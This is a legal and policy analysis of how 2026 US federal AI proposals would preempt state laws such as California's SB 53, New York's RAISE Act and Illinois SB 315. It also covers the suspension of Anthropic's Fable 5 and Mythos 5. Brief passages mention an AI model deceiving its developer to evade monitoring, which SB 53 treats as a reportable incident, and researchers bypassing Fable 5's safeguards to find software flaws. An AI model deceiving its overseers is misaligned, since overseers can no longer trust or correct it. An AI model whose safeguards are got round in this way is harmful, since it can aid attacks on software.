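Title VI of the draft, which covers the most advanced AI systems, has no clause that displaces state law. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. A state could still require its own test of whether a model is useful for making biological weapons, a requirement that section 121 of the Obernolte–Trahan draft would block.

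Section 1701 would probably not protect such a law, because the law would be specific to AI, so a developer could argue that the federal program leaves no room for state rules. That argument would be difficult to make because Section 603 gives the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent framework for federal oversight, which suggests that Congress would not yet have settled on one. Narrower conflicts are more likely. For example, the program would offer classified testing, so a state could not order a company to publish classified results.

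Blackburn's December 2025 plan was different. According to Section 4 of her office's section-by-section summary, it would have required large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have preempted state laws on frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk". Obernolte and Trahan later proposed much the same combination of federal requirements and preemption in the FRONTIER Act.

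The March table of contents has no title for the risk-management duties, but it still includes the Department of Energy program, which the summary listed separately. Blackburn appears to have dropped the duties and the preemption together, so developers would not have to meet those federal duties but would still be subject to the state laws that the preemption would have blocked.

The summary also described a provision that would "largely preempt state laws addressing digital replicas". This doesn't match the March clause well, because that clause spares existing claims. However, "largely" allows for exceptions, and the clause may not have changed. The savings clause for generally applicable law is nearly the same in both documents.

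The other important change is that the March text would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. In December, Blackburn had proposed only to narrow its shield for platforms, for instance by denying it to those that purposely facilitate criminal content. Section 230 preempts inconsistent state law, so its repeal would let states hold platforms liable where federal law now prevents it.

### Why accounts of the draft disagree

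Some accounts, such as the law firm Jones Walker's January analysis, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), describe the December plan. The analysis reported that the bill would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, which was correct for the summary. It also warned companies that their compliance costs would not fall, even though preemption "eliminates the need to track multiple state regimes". Under the March text, companies would still have to track those regimes while also meeting the new federal duties. This strengthens Jones Walker's main criticism that the bill regulates heavily despite being presented as deregulatory.

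Other accounts repeat the sponsor's framing. The news site MeriTalk reported that the draft "would preempt state laws" but didn't say which ones. *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aspires to Unify U.S. Tech Strategy*, an article on Techstrong.ai, called the draft a bid to "dismantle" the patchwork of state laws. *Emerging Federal AI Policy*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, described a section-by-section summary of the bill and the executive order's "single federal rulebook".

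Endorsements published by the sponsor encouraged this impression. Mike Davis, who runs the conservative legal group Article III Project, said in the December announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office that Trump's order set a policy of ending "the 50-state patchwork" and that her bill "puts that vision into action". Davis also described the policy as stopping state mandates on "algorithmic discrimination", but none of the four clauses in the table mentions such mandates. Blackburn's office still repeated the endorsement in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued after the text was public.

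At least one report seems to have confused the Blackburn draft with the White House framework. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* described a proposal to limit state regulation of AI development while preserving some consumer protection powers. That is much closer to the White House framework than to Blackburn's text. The article also says her draft came out on Friday, the day the White House published its framework, but she released it that Wednesday.

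A Latham & Watkins article lists "preempting state law" among the bill's broad implications in its opening summary, but its discussion of the text calls the bill "a more limited approach" than the White House wants. These statements are compatible, since the bill does preempt some state law, but the second gives a much better idea of how much.

The text supports the limited reading. Under the draft, a company would still have to obey every stricter state law on chatbots or children's safety, and those laws could still differ from state to state. Blackburn's defenders could answer, perhaps rightly, that "one federal rulebook" means only that the country would have national rules for the first time, and that strong federal protections would give states less reason to write their own.

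The better defense of the broad accounts is that the draft was a starting point, as Duball presents it in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*: a negotiating position for Congress while the White House considered its options on preemption. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, reported that by June the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and federal age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws. The first two bills make up Titles IV and XII of Blackburn's draft. The White House would not have needed to bargain for preemption if their clauses had already provided what it wanted.

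## What does the White House framework ask Congress to do?

The White House wants Congress to block far more state law than Blackburn's draft would, while placing few federal duties on AI developers. Its framework makes just over thirty recommendations, according to Kraus (2026) in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*. The first six of its seven parts cover children, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, and education and jobs.

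### The general test

In the seventh part of its framework, the White House recommends that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". It then lists three things states should not do and three kinds of state law Congress should leave in force.

| States should not | Congress should not preempt |
| --- | --- |
| Regulate AI development | Generally applicable laws, as enforced against AI developers and users |
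| "Unduly burden" the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it | Zoning laws and other powers over where AI infrastructure goes |
| Penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models | Rules on a state's own use of AI, for instance in policing or schools |

The White House's phrase "undue burdens" is what lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a rule. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers can tell in advance whether they are breaking it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and drivers may not know what it requires until a court decides. The White House doesn't explain whose burden counts. If a state made every chatbot company file an annual safety report that cost $40,000 to prepare, Google would hardly notice the cost, but a three-person startup might not be able to afford it. The White House also doesn't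 explain whether a court should consider that state's law alone or the combined cost of similar laws in other states.

Existing case law would not help much in defining an "undue burden." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* traces the phrase to a constitutional doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily in relation to their local benefits. The White House is concerned with burdens on AI instead. A state law that slowed the use of AI in local hospitals might barely affect interstate commerce and still fail the White House's test. Just Security also objects that the framework gives courts nothing like local benefits to weigh, so they would consider only the burden. That objection is a little too strong, since a court can hardly call a burden "undue" without comparing it to something, but the framework doesn't specify what the comparison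 should be.

Congress would therefore have to turn the phrase into something courts could apply. It could list the subjects states may not regulate, as Obernolte and Trahan did with model development, or keep a balancing test and specify which costs and benefits to weigh. It could also let an existing agency decide which state laws are too burdensome, though its decisions might change with each administration. If Congress copied the phrase into a statute, companies would challenge state laws one at a time, and courts could rule differently on similar laws.

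### The three limits on states

The limit on regulating AI development isn't qualified by "unduly," so even a cheap and sensible state rule would be preempted. The White House justifies this by calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Just Security replies that these are reasons for Congress to regulate development but don't explain why states can't. The White House doesn't define development, so the boundary would be harder to draw than in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which includes a definition. Just Security gives the example of AI agents that adjust their own parameters while carrying out tasks for a customer, which would put them in development and deployment at the same time.

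The limit on burdening lawful activity would affect laws on how people use AI. Kraus thinks it may be aimed at laws like Colorado's, which would require businesses to carry out yearly impact assessments when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or lending. A manager who made the same decisions without AI would still have to obey anti-discrimination law but would not need an assessment. The principle seems fair if the software does what the manager would have done, but Just Security argues that AI can change the activity itself. A shop may lawfully set its own prices, but when competitors feed private data into the same pricing program, the program can coordinate their prices faster and more widely than antitrust law was designed to handle.

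Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has suggested an even broader reading. Kraus reports that Kratsios was asked about a New York bill that would make companies liable when their chatbots practice certain professions without a license, for example by giving legal advice. Kratsios indicated that the administration would also want to preempt state laws "banning particular verticals". The text doesn't clearly support this, because a person who practices law without a license is already breaking the law.

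### Liability for what other people do

The limit on third-party liability covers more than model development because third parties usually act after a model is released. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake bank emails, and the company running the chatbot leaves the account open despite repeated complaints. A state law fining the company for this would regulate how it runs a service, not how it trained the model, so Section 121 of the Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave the law in force. The limit that the White House wants Congress to pass would block the law if a court decided that the state was punishing the company for the scammer's conduct.

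The state could answer that it was punishing the company's own failure to close the account. Under product liability law, states have long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. According to Just Security, the framework would override that principle for AI. But the White House also wants states to keep enforcing general laws against AI developers, and negligence and product liability are general laws. The framework doesn't explain which recommendation prevails when the two conflict, or whether "penalize" covers damages paid to a victim as well as fines.

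The wording of this limit excludes some cases. For example, it would not obviously stop a family from suing the developer of a chatbot that encouraged their relative to commit suicide, because no third party would necessarily have broken the law.

### What states would keep

The protection for general laws is hard to interpret because the White House says it includes "particular laws to protect children", which could mean child-safety laws written specifically for AI. Kraus thinks a narrower reading is possible. Under that reading, states could enforce a general ban on child sexual abuse material against someone who made it with AI, but they could lose their laws on chatbots for minors. The framework's first part supports the narrower reading because it asks Congress to preserve "generally applicable laws protecting children". This would protect fewer state laws than Trump's December 2025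 order, which said state child-safety laws should not be preempted.

Just Security doubts that general laws are enough. It says the industry first opposes AI-specific laws by arguing that existing law already covers the harm, then argues in court that existing law doesn't apply. In lawsuits over suicide and violence, chatbot developers have argued that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots because they are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to users who treat a chatbot as a therapist. Companies are entitled to raise these defenses, and courts may reject them. If courts accept them, a state would normally respond by passing a law about chatbots, but the framework could prevent that.

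The framework also protects a narrower set of data-center laws than the December order. It covers zoning and other powers that "determine the placement" of AI infrastructure. A town could still refuse a site for a data center, but a state limit on the center's water use might not be protected.

The White House framework would give states more control over their own use of AI than a near-final version of the 2025 moratorium would have. Kraus recalls that this version protected state purchasing rules only if they made it easier to adopt AI. The framework has no such condition, so a state could ban its police from using face recognition.

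### Few federal duties in return

The White House asks for more regulation on child safety than on any other subject. It wants Congress to require AI services likely to be used by minors to check ages in a "commercially reasonable" way, for example by having a parent confirm the child's age. It also wants those services to have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and parents to have tools to manage privacy, screen time and content. But it warns Congress to avoid vague content standards and "open-ended liability". Kraus notes that this warning could be used against many child-safety bills.

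The White House makes one recommendation about the dangers of the most advanced models. Congress should ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any security concerns, partly by consulting the developers. Kratsios later said that the agencies need "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate models. The recommendation would not require developers to hand over models or answer agencies' questions.

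The White House also opposes creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. It would rely on industry-led standards and on existing agencies, each in its own field. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration could oversee a diagnostic tool, but no agency has general responsibility for a model that can be used in many fields.

The framework proposes no safety duties specific to frontier model developers. It does not call for mandatory tests, safety reports, incident reports or audits. Its child-safety duties would apply to a frontier developer with a popular chatbot, but also to a small company offering a homework app built on someone else's model.

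On frontier safety, the framework is closer to the 2025 moratorium than to a federal replacement for state laws. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, infers in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and then decline to regulate it itself. Supporters of the framework see state laws as the main danger. In Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, David Sacks said that fifty different regimes could stifle innovation and cause America to lose its lead in AI.

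### The June order on early access

Within three months, the administration wanted to see some models before their release. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies sixty days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for reviewing the strongest models.

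The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release. A rejected draft from May had allowed ninety days, and some industry officials wanted fourteen, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

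Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Another Just Security article points out that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the order cites no such authority. As written, the order fits the March framework well. It relies on existing agencies, calls for cooperation and builds the technical capacity that the White House had recommended.

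### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

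The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

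The Commerce Department's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a letter telling one company that it needed a license to export a particular item. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay argues that this is hard to reconcile with how the rules treat ordinary software, which people can also reverse engineer. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

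### Licensing without a statute

OpenAI was the next company to accept limits. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The company also said, according to the same report, that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

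In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. No single step created a license, but after the action against Anthropic, any developer had reason to treat a government request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar complaint, describing the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

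"Licensing" is literally accurate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the Commerce letter required a license. For other models it is a prediction about how companies will behave, which GPT-5.6 supports. When Commerce lifted the controls, it cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. It also reserved the right to impose the requirement again, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

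These events are hard to reconcile with a light-touch policy. The administration could say that the framework was about legislation and that it never gave up its existing national security powers. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But under a light-touch policy, companies should also know what the government expects of them, and they have little information about that. The administration finished the voluntary process in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the process, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

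In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The March framework doesn't ask Congress for such a process. Neither the June order nor the export controls set aside state AI laws, so frontier developers still had to follow those laws while also dealing with an unpublished federal review.

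## What would happen to particular state laws under each proposal?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block most of the safety duties that California, New York and Illinois have put on frontier developers, and probably a California law on training data. The Blackburn draft would leave all eight laws described below in force. The White House framework is worded too loosely to be sure what would happen to most of them.

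### Eight state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when releasing the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

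New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and that repeat violations can cost $3 million instead of $1 million. Large developers must also keep a current filing with the state about their ownership and business.

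The Illinois law, SB 315, copies most of this and adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and risk-management plans start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

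California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether copyright protects any of it. It has applied since 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, arguing that the information is a trade secret. In March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

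California's SB 942 covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting their own output. These duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Further duties for online platforms and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028.

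Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending. The legislature postponed it and in 2026 replaced it with SB 189, whose requirements Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to AI.

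Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people the right to control the use of their voice, including simulations of it. It also makes companies liable for distributing tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

### The effects side by side

The middle column gives opinions on the June draft from a sponsor's office and from lawyers. The other answers are inferences from the texts of the proposals and the state laws.

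| State law | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Sponsor's or lawyers' view of that draft | Blackburn draft | White House framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Partly blocked | Trahan's office: "federalized"; DLA Piper: could be preempted | Kept | Partly blocked |
| New York RAISE Act | Partly blocked | Same as for SB 53 | Kept | Partly blocked |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly blocked | Same as for SB 53 | Kept | Partly blocked |
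| California AB 2013 | Unclear, probably blocked | Trahan's office: blocked; Bullock: almost certainly blocked | Kept | Unclear, probably blocked |
| California SB 942 | Kept | Trahan's office: partly blocked | Kept | Unclear |
| Colorado SB 189 | Partly blocked | Bullock: almost certainly blocked | Kept | Unclear |
| California SB 243 | Kept | DLA Piper: companion-bot laws unaffected; Bullock: chatbot laws uncertain | Kept | Unclear |
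| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Kept | None found | Kept | Unclear |

### SB 53, duty by duty

Section 121 of the Obernolte–Trahan draft distinguishes between development and deployment, and SB 53 contains duties relating to both. A court could strike out some of these duties and leave the rest, because SB 53 is severable and provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

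| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | When it applies | Likely result under section 121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Mostly before deployment | Mostly blocked |
| Review the framework yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Large developers | Continuously | Mostly blocked |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | Kept |
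| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Before or at deployment | Unclear |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Before and after deployment | Partly blocked |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Before and after deployment | Partly blocked |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At any time | Mostly kept |
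| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | At any time | Probably kept |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. Section 121 gives almost the same activity as an example of development. California could answer that it doesn't set any thresholds and only requires companies to disclose theirs. But SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company has written that it will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, the state can penalize it for skipping the test, which is regulation of development even though the company chose the test.

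The developer's duty to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft would also be preempted. A few parts of the framework might still be required, such as the plan for responding to incidents involving a model already on the market.

Every frontier developer must publish a **release report** giving a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. A company can comply at the moment of release, a stage that section 121 leaves to the states, and none of the required disclosures dictate how it builds the model.

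The large developers' reports are harder to classify because they come out at the same time but summarize risk assessments the company carried out under its framework. If section 121 blocked the framework, California might still be able to require a summary of any assessments a company chose to make. A company that made none would have nothing to summarize, so the duty could remain in law but have very little effect.

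**Internal use.** A court would probably hold that deployment means making a model available to outsiders. Employees' use of an unreleased model would then count as development, and California could no longer require reports on its risks. It could still require them for a released model that employees also use. But the reports are most valuable for unreleased models, because nobody outside the company can examine those.

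The same distinction applies to incident reports. SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report it. Section 121 would probably leave that duty in place if customers were already using the model, but would probably block it if the model were still in training, because the duty would then concern the model's development.

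**False statements and whistleblowers.** The ban on false statements mostly concerns what a company tells the public, and a state's general law on deceptive business practices would cover many of the same lies. The whistleblower rules bar a company from punishing certain safety staff who report a danger, and require large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These are employment rules, and it would be a stretch to call them regulation of model development.

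The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan includes whistleblower protection among the standards that the draft would make federal. If a court agreed that the draft preempts the state rules, employees would lose some protection. Bullock notes that the federal section protects only people who report a violation of federal law. SB 53 also protects those who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

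### Are the three frontier laws preempted?

DLA Piper wrote that the June draft "could preempt" several state laws that impose duties on developers, including all three frontier laws. That is correct but incomplete. The SB 53 analysis suggests that each state would lose the core of its law and keep some of the rest. New York and Illinois could probably still collect ownership filings, because those filings don't regulate what a company does to a model. The Illinois audit would mostly disappear, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the state's rules, and few of those rules would remain.

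If state incident reporting survives for released models, a developer would have to report to the federal government and to three states, with deadlines ranging from 72 hours to 15 days. The sponsors presumably wanted something simpler, since Trahan's office promises "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Implied preemption would probably not remove the state requirements, because a company could comply with every law by meeting the earliest deadline. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, avoids this overlap by barring states from adding obligations on several subjects, including incident reporting.

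California's SB 53 already provides a less drastic way than preemption to avoid duplicate reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. The June draft might not qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of an incident is broader than the states' because it doesn't require harm, but also narrower because it omits models that deceive their developers.

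Lawyers also disagree about how much companies need relief from these three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they are already a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork. For frontier safety alone, Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate. The deadlines, penalties and audits differ, but a company that met the strictest version of each duty would be close to complying everywhere.

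At least one press account misreported the draft's effect on Illinois's SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) mentions SB 315 and several other state measures, then reports that the draft "would not override those laws". But Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of the laws the draft would federalize.

### The list from Trahan's office

The list is in the *Frequently Asked Questions* that the office prepared for the draft's release. It sorts state laws into three groups:

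- **"Federalize":** SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315.
- **"Preempt":** AB 2013 and part of SB 942, as examples of laws that specifically regulate model development.
- **"Preserve":** laws on deployment and use, common-law remedies, and general laws such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Section 121 would have the same effect on the state law in either case. However, Congress would replace the frontier laws with binding federal duties, while smaller developers would have no duties in place of those under AB 2013.

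Some accounts add part of a third California law, AB 1008. Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) attributes this to Roll Call's report on the document from Trahan's office. Roll Call's article and the office's list both mention SB 942 but not AB 1008, so AB 1008 is probably a mistake for SB 942.

**AB 2013.** The office and Bullock both expect section 121 to block this law, and the timing of the duty supports them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires a developer to post a summary of training data "before each time" it makes a new or substantially modified system available to Californians, whereas SB 53 lets companies publish at the moment of release. Section 121 defines development as a developer's acts "with respect to" a model before deployment, and posting the summary fits those words.

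California would have two good replies. First, AB 2013 doesn't restrict what data a company may use or how it trains. It applies only if the company offers the system to the public, and section 121 expressly saves laws that govern the "offering" of AI systems. Second, AB 2013 also covers systems released since 2022, whose developers had until 1 January 2026 to post their summaries, so for a chatbot released in 2023, the duty arose long after deployment.

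A court would probably block AB 2013 for new releases. The law concerns how developers trained their models, and to answer its twelve questions a company must track details such as when it collected each dataset and when it first used it. The sponsor's list would also carry some weight, though judges rely less on a congressional office's explanation than on the text. For older systems, a court could rule either way.

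**SB 942.** The case for blocking any of this law is much weaker. The office doesn't specify which part it means, but describes the law as a watermarking requirement. A company can usually add a hidden marker to an image after the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. Some watermarking methods train the model to mark its own output, but SB 942 doesn't require them. The detection tool is a separate service for the public. If a customer who licenses the system disables the labeling, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of finding out, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50*. All of these steps take place at or after deployment.

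The office explains that the draft has a federal body develop voluntary standards "in lieu of" mandatory ones. But voluntary standards don't displace a state law by themselves, and section 121 covers only the regulation of development, so the sponsors would need another clause to block SB 942.

**AB 1008.** Section 121 would probably spare this law, even if the reports about it were right. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) describes how the law amended California's general consumer privacy statute so that personal information includes information in AI systems that can output it. A woman could use the law to ask a company to delete her home address from a chatbot that keeps repeating it. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* warns that developers might have to alter a system every time someone makes such a request, which would bring the law closer to regulating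 development. But the request comes after release, and the right belongs to a privacy statute that covers businesses of all kinds. Trahan's office lists consumer privacy laws among the general laws that the draft would preserve.

### Colorado, Texas and companion chatbots

Bullock thinks section 121 would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's SB 189, but that seems too strong for the whole statute. Section 121 preserves any state law governing the "use" of an AI system, so Colorado could still regulate how employers and lenders use AI to make decisions. Duties on developers before release are more likely to be preempted. For example, a requirement to assess a hiring model for bias before selling it would clearly regulate development. A duty to give customers documents at the time of sale would raise the same difficulty as SB 53's release reports.

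Bullock also puts Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA, in the almost certain category. One of its provisions prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. This example is awkward for the sponsors because few people would call that prohibition a burden on innovation, yet section 121 has no exception for it. The practical loss would be limited because section 121 would still let states prohibit distributing such a system, as TRAIGA does, and general criminal laws on the material would stay in force. But Texas might be unable to use TRAIGA until someone released the system.

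Bullock is less sure about chatbot laws that companies might be able to obey only by retraining the model, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. California's SB 243 mostly avoids this problem, because an operator can show a reminder or a crisis-line number without changing the model's weights. DLA Piper's view of companion-bot laws is therefore probably right for California, whether or not Idaho's law is preempted.

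Tennessee's ELVIS Act is even safer from preemption. Its rule on tools applies when a company distributes a tool or makes it available, which is deployment. The rule depends on what the finished tool is for, not on how it was trained. A company could argue that the rule in effect controls what it builds, just as the Supreme Court found that California's ban on selling certain pig meat controlled how slaughterhouses operated. But that ban depended on how the slaughterhouse had treated the animal.

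### Why Blackburn's draft would keep all eight

The Blackburn draft's preemption clauses don't cover frontier safety, training data, content labels or algorithmic discrimination, so of the state laws discussed here, they could preempt only the chatbot law and the ELVIS Act.

SB 243's requirement to remind minors every three hours is weaker than the draft's chatbot rules, so a company that obeyed the federal rules would also satisfy the state requirement, and there is no conflict. California's suicide-prevention procedure would still add protection for adults.

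Tennessee, which is Blackburn's own state, would keep the ELVIS Act because the draft's clause on digital replicas spares existing rights to sue.

For all eight laws, "kept" means that no clause in the draft displaces them. A court could still find a narrow conflict, such as one over classified test results.

### The White House's unclear answers

The framework would have Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which would preempt at least as much of the frontier laws as section 121 would. It could preempt more because it has no exception for laws that apply at or after deployment, so a state would also have to show that its requirements for incident reports or ownership filings were not an undue burden. AB 2013 would probably be preempted for the same reasons as under section 121, and California could not rely on that section's wording about "offering" to save it.

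The outcome for SB 942 depends on whether labeling is an undue burden on a lawful activity. Making a picture with AI is usually lawful, and someone who paints one by hand doesn't have to label it. But the law applies only to services with more than a million monthly users, and adding a hidden marker probably costs a company of that size little. Colorado's position has improved since the White House published the framework. The 2024 act was an obvious target for preemption, and its lighter replacement is easier to defend as not unduly burdensome.

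SB 243 protects both children and adults. If the framework's protection for child-safety laws covers laws written for AI, California could keep the reminders for minors but would still have to defend the suicide procedure for adults as not unduly burdensome.

The ELVIS Act's basic right applies to human impersonators as well as software, so it looks like the kind of general law the White House would preserve. The act's rule on tools is more vulnerable to preemption. A developer could argue that Tennessee was punishing it for what its customers did with the tool, and Tennessee could reply that the developer chose to distribute a product whose main purpose was unauthorized copying. The White House also wants explicit federal protection against digital replicas, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft does not mention them. If Congress passed such a protection,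 whether Tennessee's law survived would depend on the federal statute's preemption clause.

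## How long would state laws be blocked, and when would federal duties begin?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws on model development for three years from the day it became law. Its main duties for large developers would begin up to a year later and end when the preemption does, so they would apply for about two of the three years. The Blackburn draft's clauses on state law never expire. The White House framework has no dates. It recommends which state laws Congress should preempt but not for how long.

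### What the three-year limit covers

The U.S. House of Representatives print of the Obernolte–Trahan draft has separate sunset clauses for preemption (section 121), transparency and incident reporting (section 111), audits (section 112) and the statutory basis of CAISI, the Commerce Department center that would run the federal program (section 102). All four would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renews them. CAISI already exists without its own statute, so the department could keep it open afterwards, but it would lose its power to license auditors.

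The whistleblower section has no end date, but it would protect fewer reports once the other sections lapsed, because there would be fewer federal AI rules to violate.

### A timeline from 1 January 2027

The table assumes that the draft becomes law on 1 January 2027, a date chosen only to make counting easy. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed must start again in the next one.

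| Date | Event under the Obernolte–Trahan draft |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | States must stop enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development; federal release reports begin |
| 2 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to establish CAISI under the new statute |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open its channels for incident and risk reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks and hire their first auditor |
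| 1 July 2028 | Second audit engagement |
| 1 January 2029 | Third audit engagement |
| 1 July 2029 | Fourth audit engagement |
| 1 January 2030 | Preemption, transparency duties, audits and CAISI's statutory basis all lapse |

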